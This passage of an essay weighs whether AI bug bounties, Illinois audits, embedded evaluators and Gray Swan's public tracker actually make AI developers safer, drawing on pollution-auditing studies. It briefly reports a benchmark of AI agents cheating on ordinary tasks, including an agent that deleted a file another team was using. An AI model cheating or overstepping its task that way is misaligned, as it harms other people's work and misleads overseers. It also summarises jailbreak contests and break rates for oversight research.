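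Companies in the program were dirtier for their sector than companies outside it, and they improved no faster. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the rest. The study gives good reason to doubt that the program sped up improvement, but it doesn't establish that the program made members worse.

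The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully advertise cleaner factories. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the program had probably not contributed to the drop. Likewise, if an AI developer's products become safer after it opens a bounty, the improvement alone doesn't show that the bounty helped.

King and Lenox suggest that a program like Responsible Care can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike. They contrast it with a nuclear power safety program that another researcher judged highly successful, and that was backed by a government regulator with the power to shut plants down. They propose that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Responsible Care later moved in that direction. An industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua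 study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the program had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification.

### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Third-party verification can fail too. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and a plant that broke the limits could lose its electricity supply. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

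Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

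Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

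The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would be weak alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The results also depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. About three in ten plants filed no audit under either system.

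### What carries over to bounties

Bounty researchers have the opposite incentive to Gujarat's auditors. They earn money by finding problems, so they are more likely to exaggerate a flaw than to hide one. The conflict of interest lies with whoever judges the report, usually the developer or a platform the developer pays.

Repeating a sample of the judgments is therefore the part of the Gujarat system that bounties could most easily copy. An outside expert could re-examine a random 20% of the reports that a developer had rejected or rated as minor. If the developer had wrongly closed 15 reports, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is:

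0.8^15 = 3.5%.

For a program that closed 400 reports a year, the expert would have to examine 80. At half a day each, that would take 40 days, and a large AI developer could easily pay for the expert's time.

The comparison has limits. Experts may disagree about how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, whereas two laboratories measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator to enforce them, but no regulator rules on a rejected bounty report. King and Lenox could do their study only because American factories have to report their emissions, and AI developers publish nothing comparable about flaws in their systems. Neither study tested open entry or the size of rewards, so the case for those features rests on evidence from ordinary bounties.

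### Seven features to look for

A substantive bounty should cover the most dangerous hazards, which a reader can check by comparing its rules with the developer's own safety policy. If the policy lists help with biological weapons as a top danger but the bounty pays only for website flaws, the bounty doesn't test what the developer says it fears most. A developer could also easily make the scope look wide by listing a hazard and then setting conditions that few reports can meet. Paid reports in each serious category are therefore better evidence that the bounty improves safety than a list of covered hazards.

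Outsiders should be able to enter without the developer choosing them. This is easy to verify but also easy to offer, because a developer that judges every report can let everyone in and still reject whatever it likes. Open entry is therefore weak evidence of whether a bounty improves safety or mostly signals it. When a developer has a good reason to select people, as with weapons jailbreaks, it should report how many applicants it accepts and how many of those are new. Anthropic invited about half of its 800 applicants in 2024.

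Somebody other than the developer should be able to settle disputes over whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. The Gujarat experiment supports this feature most directly. A developer could appoint a friendly judge, so readers should ask who picks and pays the judge and how often the judge has ruled against the developer. A record of such rulings would be strong evidence for the safety view, because it is hard to fake when each ruling costs the developer money or embarrasses it.

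Fixes need deadlines, and the developer should publish how often it meets them. A promise to fix flaws "promptly" resembles the Responsible Care codes, which called for effort without specifying amounts. Even a published rate can mislead if the developer counts a first attempt as a fix or leaves out reports that it closed without changing anything. The rate is more reliable if the researchers who reported the flaws have confirmed the fixes. Missed deadlines are consistent with the signalling view, but an honest company with too few engineers, as Zoom was, can miss them too.

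Researchers should be able to publish after a fixed date without the developer's permission. This right is hard to fake because researchers can quote the rule if the company objects. For weapons jailbreaks, a reasonable substitute is the right to describe the developer's response while leaving out the dangerous details. Anthropic has accepted similar terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its own risk assessments of the company (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) explains in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic can't veto publication but can remove information in a few pre-agreed categories, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. If a bounty bans researchers from publishing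 anything, even after a fix, that supports the view that it mostly signals safety.

A developer should report its bounty payouts by severity, giving the number of flaws and the total paid at each level. These figures take almost no effort to publish and are easy to fake unless someone independent checks a sample of the severity ratings. Checked figures would support the view that bounties make developers safer.

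Finally, a finding should be able to delay or change a release. Readers can look for testing before release, a stated result that would stop it, and a specific change that followed a report. Nobody can check a developer's claim that it would have delayed a product, but an actual delay costs revenue, so a company that cared only about appearances would avoid one. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that Anthropic delayed the public release of Claude Mythos because of what its own tests showed about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer will therefore sometimes accept the lost revenue, though in this case the evidence came from its staff and not from a bounty.

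### Four programs compared

The table applies these features to four programs. "Unknown" means that public information doesn't settle the question.

| Feature | Anthropic's public security bounty | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI's biology program | Google's AI program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the most serious hazards | No, excludes jailbreaks | Partly: covers hijacked agents, excludes jailbreaks | Yes, universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Partly: covers attacks on users and model theft, excludes jailbreaks |
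| Open to people the developer hasn't chosen | Yes, except people under US sanctions | Yes | No, by application | Yes |
| Outside judge for disputes | No, Anthropic has "sole discretion" | Unknown | No, none in the published terms | Unknown |
| Fix deadlines and published rates | No deadline or published rate | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: says one in six early reports led to "key improvements" |
| Right to publish after a fixed date | No, requires written confirmation | Unknown | No, confidentiality agreement | Unknown |
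| Payouts reported by severity | No, totals only | No, a count and an average only | No, no results published | No, totals only |
| Findings can delay or change a release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only four of the 28 entries are a clear yes, and three of those are for open entry, the weakest evidence on the list. Only the biology program targets a danger of mass casualties, but it is also the most closed.

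Ten entries are unknown. For instance, OpenAI may have changed a safeguard after a report from its biology program. But a developer with a good record would gain from publishing it, so continued silence is some evidence of a poor record. The evidence isn't strong, because lawyers and security staff often prefer silence whatever the results.

Counting the entries marked yes would be a bad way to rank the developers, because it would give open entry the same weight as an outside judge and encourage companies to add the easiest features first. The table also leaves out Anthropic's invitation-only tests of its safeguards against weapons jailbreaks, which would do better than its public bounty. A company's full set of programs can be more substantive than any one of them.

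### The audits Illinois will require

Unlike bug bounties, some outside checks follow rules that the developer doesn't write. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor will examine whether the developer complies with the state's AI safety law and whether its internal controls work.

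An auditor can see much more of a company than a bounty researcher can. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois's frontier AI safety law requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The law also sets requirements for screening auditors for conflicts of interest and for publishing their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys an advanced model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026).

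But the developer still hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says that the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer and that the fee can't depend on the result. Those rules prevent the crudest deals, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

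*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to reduce this problem. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment systems that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, as the central fund did in Gujarat.

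The standard an auditor applies matters as much as who the auditor is. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says the auditor will assess whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law. Many of the law's requirements concern a safety framework that the developer writes itself, so a company could write a weak framework, follow it and pass. Similarly, a chemical company could follow the Responsible Care codes without cutting its emissions faster than other companies.

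An audit is also unlikely to reveal an attack that nobody has tried. Auditors who read a developer's records can learn that it skipped a promised test or ignored the result. But finding a new jailbreak usually requires attacking the model, and a bounty can pay hundreds of people to do that.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to show how much trust an audit deserves. Current AI audits reach the first level at best. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit will miss many of those changes unless someone also checks between audits.

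### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators could do some of that checking. They have roughly the same access as employees, so they can watch a model during training and talk to the people deciding whether to release it. Сизов reports that six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. They may see a warning that staff raised and managers overruled, which a bounty researcher would never see.

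Anthropic is also paying the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of capacity. It acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic also says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator itself. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so, but Accenture still has a financial incentive to please a very large client.

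Funding can create a conflict of interest even without a contract. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. Publishing these figures lets readers take the influence into account, though it doesn't remove it.

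### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models without waiting for a developer to set the scope. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. The company says it publishes every result, so a developer can't hide a bad one. It keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data.

Gray Swan's tracker runs the same tests on different companies' models and measures how often they fail. A bounty can't measure this because the number of reports also depends on how many people looked. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological weapons, 2.9% of attempts broke through on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 24 tries on the first model and 11 on the second for a better than even chance of success.

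The tracker also covers behaviour that no attacker causes. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Each model is tested on 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, and cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. A developer would learn little new from a single report of such a case, but customers can learn a great deal from a cheating rate of 62.8%.

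Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through public contests with cash prizes, which work like a bounty except that the developer isn't in charge. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the relaunched contest offered $300,000. In a contest held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 1,179 of the participants broke at least one model. Gray Swan published these totals without giving attackers the prompts.

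However, the tracker can't show what happens inside a developer. A low failure rate doesn't show whether the developer fixed its weaknesses or never had them, and the tracker covers only models that Gray Swan can access. Gray Swan also can't make anyone fix a flaw. Because the questions are private, outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's choice of questions and its grading. An independent expert could repeat a sample of its tests, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

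| Check | Who decides what to examine | What it sees best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Researchers, within the developer's rules | New attacks that staff hadn't thought of | Internal decisions, and how often a failure occurs |
| Illinois audit | The auditor, within the law's requirements | Whether the company does what it promised | Attacks that nobody has tried, and weak promises |
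| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, on terms agreed with the developer | Unreleased models and decisions about them | Flaws that only a large and varied crowd would find |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | How often different companies' models fail the same test | Internal decisions and what happens to reported flaws |

One outside check could also be used to examine another. Anthropic lists its safeguard bounty among the measures that meet its own safety policy, so an auditor checking compliance with that policy would have good reason to ask for the bounty's records. With those records, the auditor could find out how long fixes took, re-rate a sample of rejected reports and fill in most of the unknown entries for a program like this. Illinois doesn't appear to require auditors to look at bounties specifically, so whether they do will probably depend on auditing standards that the industry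 hasn't settled yet.
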